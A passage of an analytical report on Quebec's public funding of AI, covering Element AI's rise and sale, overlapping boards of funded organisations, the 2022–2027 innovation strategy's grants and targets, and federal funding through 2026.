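Element AI was the most prominent test of whether public money could build a large Quebec AI company. Bengio and his partners founded it in October 2016 to develop AI for other businesses. According to Colleret and Gingras, it raised more than $130 million in 2017 from investors including Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent. The federal government lent it $5 million in 2018.

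The company had trouble turning its reputation into products. In early 2019 it did not qualify for the top group of AI suppliers to the government because it had not delivered five successful projects. It was also lobbying Quebec to buy its shares through the province's economic development fund.

In September 2019 Element AI announced a second round of $200 million. The Caisse contributed $99 million and the Quebec government $33 million, together about two-thirds of the total. The next largest investor, the consultancy McKinsey, put in about $19 million. Colleret and Gingras reasonably took the change from private to mostly public investors as a sign that private confidence was falling. They also thought the government had to step in because the failure of such a well-known company would have discredited its AI policy, but this is a guess about the government's motives.

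In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI. Colleret and Gingras put the price at 230 million dollars and the company's valuation 14 months earlier at more than 600 million, but do not specify whether these are Canadian or US dollars. The price does not show how much the Caisse and the government lost, if anything, because recent investors often have a right to be repaid before founders and employees. The *Globe and Mail* reported that the founders' stake had lost most of its value.

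The sale partly confirmed what Lomazzi and colleagues had predicted 20 months earlier, since a foreign company bought a start-up that had received large public investments. But they had mainly feared that multinationals would buy successful Quebec companies, and Element AI was struggling when ServiceNow bought it, with few profits to take abroad. The public had taken on much of the risk of a company that was finding it harder to attract private backers. Element AI is only one case, however. The Caisse had created a $250 million AI fund in 2019, and another company it supported, the online health service Dialogue, was sold to the Canadian insurer Sun Life in 2023.

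### A small group of decision-makers

Colleret and Gingras were also concerned about who controlled the grants. They listed the board members of Mila, Scale AI, IVADO, IVADO Labs and Creative Destruction Lab, along with members of CIFAR's bodies and of the federal and provincial advisory committees. They then used network-analysis software to link people who served on the same body in September 2019.

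Bengio was directly linked to 77 of the 88 people in the network. The next most connected were Martha Crago, a vice-principal of McGill, and the businesswoman Hélène Desmarais, with 43 links each. Desmarais chaired the boards of IVADO Labs and Creative Destruction Lab and co-chaired Scale AI's. Colleret and Gingras estimate that these positions made her one of the managers of more than 40% of government funding for AI infrastructure in Quebec. The bodies that Bengio helped to lead were to control more than half of that funding.

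This method treats two board members as linked even if they disagree about everything, and a map of AI boards will naturally have AI specialists at its centre. It shows who was in a position to influence spending, but not whether they did.

A more telling case is that of Pierre Boivin, who was co-chair of the steering committee when he became chairman of Mila's board in July 2017. In May 2018, the committee recommended $80 million for Mila, $15 million of it conditional on meeting agreed milestones. Colleret and Gingras stressed that this broke no law, but concluded that the committee had behaved more like an interest group than an impartial panel. The government could easily have reduced the problem by adding members from universities and industries that did not expect to benefit.

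Colleret and Gingras were equally sceptical of the language used to justify the funding. Promoters of AI said Quebec could lead the world in a revolution if it acted quickly, much as others had said of biotechnology in the 1980s and nanotechnology around 2000. Colleret and Gingras expected AI to disappoint in a similar way, but it has since advanced much faster than they thought it would. Their argument about Quebec does not depend on that prediction. The province produces about 1% of the world's scientific publications, so they thought it should keep enough expertise in all fields to use the other 99%. In 2019, by their count, Mila, Scale AI, IVADO and IVADO Labs received just over $80 million from Quebec, about $20 million more than the entire budget of the provincial council that funds research in natural sciences and engineering.

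It was also hard to find out what the organisations did with the money. When Colleret and Gingras checked in 2020, only Mila had filed a financial report with the federal corporate registry. In the year to March 2019, Mila's industry sponsorships and research contracts came to $458,000, about 3% of what it received from the two governments. The economy ministry had reports from Scale AI and IVADO Labs but refused to release them because they contained "strategic commercial information".

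### What the organisations had to report

According to the Conseil's 2023 review, ministries ran very few AI programmes themselves and gave most of the money for the private sector to a small number of organisations, chiefly Mila, Scale AI, IVADO Labs and Prompt. Each organisation signed an agreement with the government that set out its mandate, activities and eligible expenses, and could decide how to use the money within those limits.

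The Conseil defended this concentration, arguing that the organisations had come to understand the whole process from research to commercial use and had brought researchers and companies together, which studies suggest is one of the more effective kinds of support. This is a fair argument for specialised intermediaries, but it doesn't explain why their boards had to overlap so much. The Conseil also had a stake in the matter, since it had recently absorbed Forum IA Québec.

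The Conseil was more critical of how the organisations measured their work. They sent the government detailed annual reports but mostly counted activities, such as projects supported or companies helped. Such figures cannot show whether a company became more productive or would have adopted AI anyway. The Conseil concluded that there was little information for measuring the economic effects precisely, and that the PwC and Tortoise studies only partly answered the question. It recommended closer monitoring and suggested tracking patents, start-ups, private investment and companies' use of AI.

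Creative Destruction Lab's Montreal programme announced in 2022 that the companies it had helped since 2017 were worth a combined $1 billion, twice its original forecast. But a start-up's valuation is a poor guide to lasting benefits, as Element AI had lost most of its value in little more than a year.

The funding also came with almost no conditions on responsible AI. Recipients of economy ministry money did not have to show that they followed international ethical guidelines or the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles that Université de Montréal had developed with public consultation. Calls for projects did include a general ethics review, which could exclude problematic applications. Some organisations went further on their own. Creative Destruction Lab asked applicants about the risks of their technology, and Mila offered companies advice on responsible AI.

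The Conseil raised the possibility of making responsible AI a condition of funding, but noted that no government had yet done so. It thought Quebec would first need clear principles that companies could realistically apply, and a way to assess how the conditions affected innovation.

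## The second innovation strategy and new federal money, 2022–2026

On 19 May 2022 the CAQ's economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, presented Quebec's second five-year innovation strategy, the SQRI2. The government valued the strategy at more than $7.5 billion in its launch press release, *Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation 2022-2027* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2022). The strategy runs until March 2027. About 3% of the total, $217.2 million, is for AI.

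### What the $7.5 billion contains

As with the totals that ministers cited in 2017, much of the money was not new. The Québec government's *The 2022-2027 Québec Research and Innovation Investment Strategy* divides it as follows:

| Component | Planned, 2022–2027 | Additional funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spending | $2,963 million | $1,300 million |
| Investment capital | $908 million | $600 million |
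| Infrastructure | $676 million | $75 million |
| Estimated cost of tax relief | $2,971 million | None listed |
| **Total** | **$7,518 million** | **$1,975 million** |

Tax relief makes up two-fifths of the total. It consists largely of measures that companies could already use, such as research tax credits and tax holidays for foreign experts.

Of the $217.2 million for AI, $125 million is additional funding and the other $92.2 million was already in the government's plans. The AI total is a small share of the $7.5 billion, but the $125 million is equal to almost a tenth of the additional ordinary spending. The commitment was only slightly larger than that of the 2019 budget, whose measures specifically for AI came to $215.5 million over six fiscal years. Some of those measures ran until March 2024, so part of the $92.2 million may be the same money, although the strategy does not identify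 its source.

New funding appears to have partly replaced old programmes as they expired. The government put AI under its fifth priority, "promising sectors and catalyst projects", together with innovation zones, life sciences and several other fields. Funding planned for this priority before the strategy falls from $138 million in 2022–23 to $5 million in 2026–27. Even with the new funding, the total falls from $206 million to $63 million. The government published no yearly figures for AI alone, so AI funding could have changed differently.

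### From research to business use

The 2017 strategy aimed to put Quebec among the ten leading OECD members in research and innovation. The main aim of the SQRI2 is to halve the labour productivity gap between Quebec's businesses and Ontario's by 2027. Labour productivity, the value of what a worker produces in an hour, was $51.00 in Quebec and $53.90 in Ontario in 2019, measured in 2012 dollars. The government put the gap at 5.8%.

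In the second strategy, the government changed its case for funding AI. It now treated Quebec's research reputation as secured by earlier spending, and presented AI as a way to raise productivity and cope with a shortage of workers. It still promised money for university research and for training researchers. The rest was to help companies adopt AI, support early-stage AI start-ups and encourage businesses to consider the technology's effects on society. No breakdown of the money by purpose has been published, so the change of emphasis is clearer in the strategy's aims than in its budget.

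The government also planned to use AI itself, as the steering committee had recommended in 2018. In two pilot projects, the education ministry had tested AI tools for preventing students from dropping out. It set aside more than $10 million for larger projects with partners including Mila, IVADO and OBVIA.

### The 10% target

The SQRI2's only numerical target for AI is to raise the share of companies using it to 10%. The starting point was 6%, the same as in Ontario, according to a 2017–2019 Statistics Canada survey of companies with at least 20 employees.

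Later figures are not directly comparable. The 5% that Statistics Canada found in Quebec in 2021 is probably lower because the agency surveyed different companies and asked a different question, not because use fell. In its survey of business conditions, 12.2% of companies across Canada said in the second quarter of 2025 that they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 6.1% a year earlier.

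The newer survey includes small companies, which are less likely to use AI, so if Quebec is close to the national average, its companies with 20 or more employees have probably passed 10%. But this would be weak evidence that the strategy worked. The government set the target six months before the release of ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant buying or building a specialised system. A company can now start with an inexpensive subscription. Use doubled across Canada in a year, including in provinces that had no such strategy, so Quebec could have reached its target even if its grants had made no difference.

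A more useful target would measure how much companies use AI, or what they gain from it, because most Quebec manufacturers that used AI in 2021 did not use it much.

### The grants

The government continued to give most of its AI money to a few established organisations. The ministry needs cabinet approval for any grant of $1 million or more, on the recommendation of the Conseil du trésor, the cabinet committee that oversees spending. These are the main grants that the government announced or authorised:

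| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | March–April 2023 | Up to $21 million | 2022–23 to 2024–25 |
| IVADO Labs | April 2023 | Up to $24 million | From 2022–23 |
| Université Laval's AI institute | June 2023 | Up to $3 million | Until 2025 |
| IVADO | May 2024 | $8 million | Until 2026 |
| 15 AI and quantum projects | During the SQRI2 | Over $11 million | Varies by project |
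| Mila | February 2026 | $36 million | Not announced |
| Université Laval's AI institute | April 2026 | $2 million | Two years |

Together they total about $105 million, a little under half of the $217.2 million. The comparison is approximate because the list is not exhaustive and some of the project money was for quantum technology.

The cabinet authorised Mila's first grant on 22 March 2023 in *Décret 375-2023* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023), which limited payments to $7 million in each of three fiscal years. The first of those years ended nine days later, so a third of the money was assigned to a fiscal year that was already over when the government announced the grant on 12 April in *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2023). The Liberals and the CAQ had both done this on a larger scale in their first AI budgets. The grant was for Mila's running costs as well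 as for research and training, which gave the institute some freedom in how to use it.

IVADO Labs was authorised to receive slightly more than Mila that spring, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec. This fits the new emphasis on business, since IVADO Labs advises companies while Mila is mainly a research institute. The IVADO consortium received much less, with $8 million for collaborative research programmes and running costs, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

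Companies led the AI and quantum projects, which the government chose through a call for proposals run with IVADO, the trustworthy-AI initiative Confiance IA, and Quebec's industrial research groups. Each of the nine groups covers an industry or a technology and funds company research that involves public researchers. One aim of the call was to encourage ethical and responsible use of AI, according to CNW's *Plus de 11 M$ pour soutenir l'intelligence artificielle québécoise*.

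Some of the money went outside Montreal. Université Laval, in Quebec City, received up to $3 million in 2023 to develop a regional centre of AI expertise and to train and advise local companies. In April 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced another $2 million for the same purpose. The second grant, at about $1 million a year, is small compared with Mila's.

### Did Mila's funding rise?

On 27 February 2026 the new economy minister, Jean Boulet, announced $36 million for Mila. According to Mila (2026), the money was meant to strengthen university research, train and attract specialists, and help companies adopt AI. The government linked the grant to industries including aerospace, life sciences and defence.

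The $36 million is 71% more than the 2023 grant, but neither Mila's announcement nor BetaKit's report of it gives the period covered, so it is unclear whether Mila's yearly funding rose. The average would be $7.2 million a year over five years, almost the same as before, or $12 million a year over three. BetaKit reported that the money came from the SQRI2, which ends in March 2027. If Mila had to receive all of it in the strategy's last two fiscal years, the average would be $18 million a year.

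In 2018 the government pledged up to $80 million over five years, or as much as $16 million a year. The 2023 grant provided less than half that much per year. The lower amount may have been reasonable, because the earlier pledge included the cost of creating the institute, but it does not suggest that research at Mila was a growing priority.

Mila also sought a different kind of income. By February 2026 it was raising a venture capital fund with the Montreal firm Inovia, one of whose partners had sat on the steering committee. The fund had a target of US$100 million and would invest in researchers who wanted to turn their discoveries into companies.

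A month later, the industrial laboratory Luqia (2026) announced more than $141 million in provincial funding, almost four times Mila's grant. Luqia was formed by merging Quebec's national optics institute with CRIM, the computer research centre in Montreal. Much of its work is not AI, so the money doesn't belong in an AI total, but it is a further sign that Quebec was now more willing to pay for applied research.

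### Tax credits and "Prêt pour l'IA"

Tax changes may have affected more AI companies than the grants did. In April 2024 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec made 13 recommendations on public support for company research. The government had requested this advice under the SQRI2, according to CNW's *Dévoilement du rapport du Conseil de l'innovation du Québec*. The government then merged eight existing measures into one refundable tax credit for research, innovation and commercialisation, known by its French initials, CRIC. Companies can receive a refundable credit even if they owe no tax, which is important for start-ups without profits.

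The CRIC also covers some of the work between research and sale, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026). In 2018 the steering committee had wanted subsidies to extend beyond research. But companies in every field can claim the credit, so its cost cannot be counted as AI funding.

The e-business credit pays part of the wages of software and information technology workers. In its March 2025 budget, the government made significant use of AI in a company's eligible activities a condition of the credit, for tax years beginning after 2025. This gives software companies a strong reason to add AI to their products, but also a reason to describe ordinary software as AI. Officials must decide what counts as significant use.

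The 2026–27 budget included $15.3 million over five years for research organisations, according to Investment Executive, but none of it was for an AI institute. The recipients mostly study economics, taxation and productivity, so their selection is weak evidence of the government's plans for AI.

The Conseil's advice on AI itself had less visible success. In April 2023 the government asked it to lead a public discussion on how to govern the technology. About 250 experts took part, more than 420 people and organisations answered a questionnaire, and nearly 1,500 people attended a forum. *Prêt pour l'IA* ("ready for AI"; Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) contains 12 priority recommendations and 25 others based on the results.

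Their first recommendation was a framework law on AI for companies and public bodies, with stricter rules for systems that could seriously affect people's rights. Their second was an independent authority to enforce it. They also wanted Quebec to keep funding AI research, especially on ethical development and use, and to train citizens and workers.

The later grants to Mila, IVADO and Université Laval are consistent with the advice on research, but they are not good evidence that the government adopted it, because the government had already promised in 2022 to fund AI research. In its 2026 account of its achievements, the Conseil says the government drew on its tax advice for the CRIC. The Conseil also describes the consultation for *Prêt pour l'IA* at length but doesn't name any recommendation in the report that the government adopted.

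### Ottawa's larger share

Federal programmes also moved towards business use. The second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, announced in 2022, was worth $443 million over ten years, more than three times the first. Ottawa paid for research chairs through CIFAR and now also had a direct agreement with Mila. The agreement's expected results, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, include innovations, better-trained employees at partner organisations and a greater capacity to adopt or sell AI. These are close to Quebec's aims for Mila, so the two governments were paying the same institute for overlapping work.

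Ottawa also supported the other Montreal organisations. Its 2022 budget renewed the five superclusters, including Scale AI, with $750 million over six years. In 2023 the research excellence fund awarded IVADO's universities $124.5 million over seven years, a third more than the 2016 grant that helped create the consortium. A separate federal contribution, from 2025–26 to 2028–29, funds a computing cluster at Mila that researchers and companies can use, according to the Government of Canada. Quebec had identified the shortage of computing power in its 2019 budget, and six years later Ottawa was still trying to fill "immediate capacity gaps".

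In June 2026 the federal government released a new national strategy, *AI for All*, with $2.3 billion in spending. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that more than $200 million was for Mila, Amii, the Vector Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. As in 2017, there is no reason to assume an equal split, which would give Mila more than $50 million.

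Ottawa also gave the institutes national tasks. Amii received a $13 million programme to teach Canadians about AI, while Mila became responsible for open-source AI, which people can usually download, modify and use for free. On 17 September the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said new funding for Mila's task would be "in the tens of millions". Mila was still negotiating the amount, according to McLauchlan's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). It had just announced a collaboration with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to develop open-source AI for businesses.

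Even before this, Mila received more from Ottawa than from Quebec. IJF's *Mila*, an entry in the Investigative Journalism Foundation's database of lobbying disclosures, lists the government funding that the institute reported in a registration dated July 2025:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $7.87 million | 37% |
| Federal industry department | $5.87 million | 28% |
| Other federal | $0.12 million | 1% |
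| Quebec's economy ministry | $7.24 million | 34% |
| City of Montreal | $0.12 million | 1% |
| **Total** | **$21.23 million** | |

If CIFAR's money counts as federal, Ottawa provided 65% of Mila's government funding and Quebec 34%. These shares exclude Mila's income from companies and donors. Quebec's amount is close to the $7 million yearly limit in the 2023 decree.

IVADO depends on Ottawa even more. Its federal grant averages almost $18 million a year, while Quebec's $8 million grant is at most about $4 million a year. Ottawa therefore provides more than 80% of the annual funding from these two grants. Quebec's money may still matter more than its size suggests, because it can pay for running costs and local services that a federal research grant does not cover.

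### The promise of continuous evaluation

In the SQRI2, the government promised to strengthen accountability and evaluate its measures continuously. It would collect better performance indicators, reassess the organisations it funded and adjust the strategy as it went. The Conseil would publish an Innovation Barometer with data on about 20 industries. The government admitted that its indicators depended on many bodies, including federal departments, as well as the strategy. They could show whether Quebec's economy was improving, but not how much of this was due to the SQRI2.

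The mid-term review took place at a one-day meeting in Montreal on 11 October 2024. The government had invested nearly $3.2 billion in the strategy's first two years, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation 2022-2027* (2024). The government's main evidence of success was that the productivity gap with Ontario had fallen from 6.9% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2023.

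But the strategy had put the 2019 gap at 5.8%. Statistics Canada often revises such figures, which may explain the difference, but the press release did not mention a revision. Quebec had already met its main target of halving the 2019 gap if that gap was 6.9% (a target of 3.45%), but not quite if it was 5.8% (a target of 2.9%). In either case, the gap had been closing since 2019, three years before the strategy began.

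The press release did not mention AI, so it gave neither the amount spent on AI nor the share of companies using it, although the government had set a target for that share. The Barometer did not provide these figures either. By 2026 the Conseil had published 14 industry analyses, from furniture to mining, but none was specifically about AI.

The Conseil was also poorly placed to judge the strategy independently. Its director general, Luc Sirois, had signed one of the strategy's introductory messages. Its chair was the rector of Université Laval, which received two of the AI grants, and its board included the head of Scale AI. The steering committee had faced the same kind of conflict of interest.

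A year after the review, someone used Quebec's access to information law to request any documents detailing the strategy's spending and results, such as evaluations or annual progress reports. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, which received the request on 10 October 2025, released some documents and referred the person to others that it had already given to the legislature. It withheld the rest, saying that they were drafts, were meant for the minister, or contained information that could harm a negotiation or give someone an advantage.

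The ministry did not say whether any of the withheld documents was an evaluation. In the slides it released, it repeated the productivity figures and called for more progress on the share of companies doing research. An evaluation that only the ministry can read does little for accountability. Governments have legitimate reasons to protect drafts and commercial information, but the ministry could have published any finished evaluation with the sensitive parts removed.

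### What expires in March 2027

As of December 2026, the SQRI2 has less than four months left. The federal agreement with Mila under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which Ottawa has already extended once, is due to end in the same fiscal year. Quebec's grant to IVADO covers a period ending in 2026. The federal grants for IVADO's research and Mila's computing cluster run longer, and *AI for All* should bring Mila more money.

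The Quebec government elected in October 2026 therefore has to decide early in its term whether to replace the province's AI funding. Quebec usually presents its budget in March, just before the fiscal year ends. If the province does not renew its support, Montreal's AI institutes will stay open but depend even more on Ottawa, whose priorities for them are national. Companies would still have the tax credits, which do not expire with the strategy.
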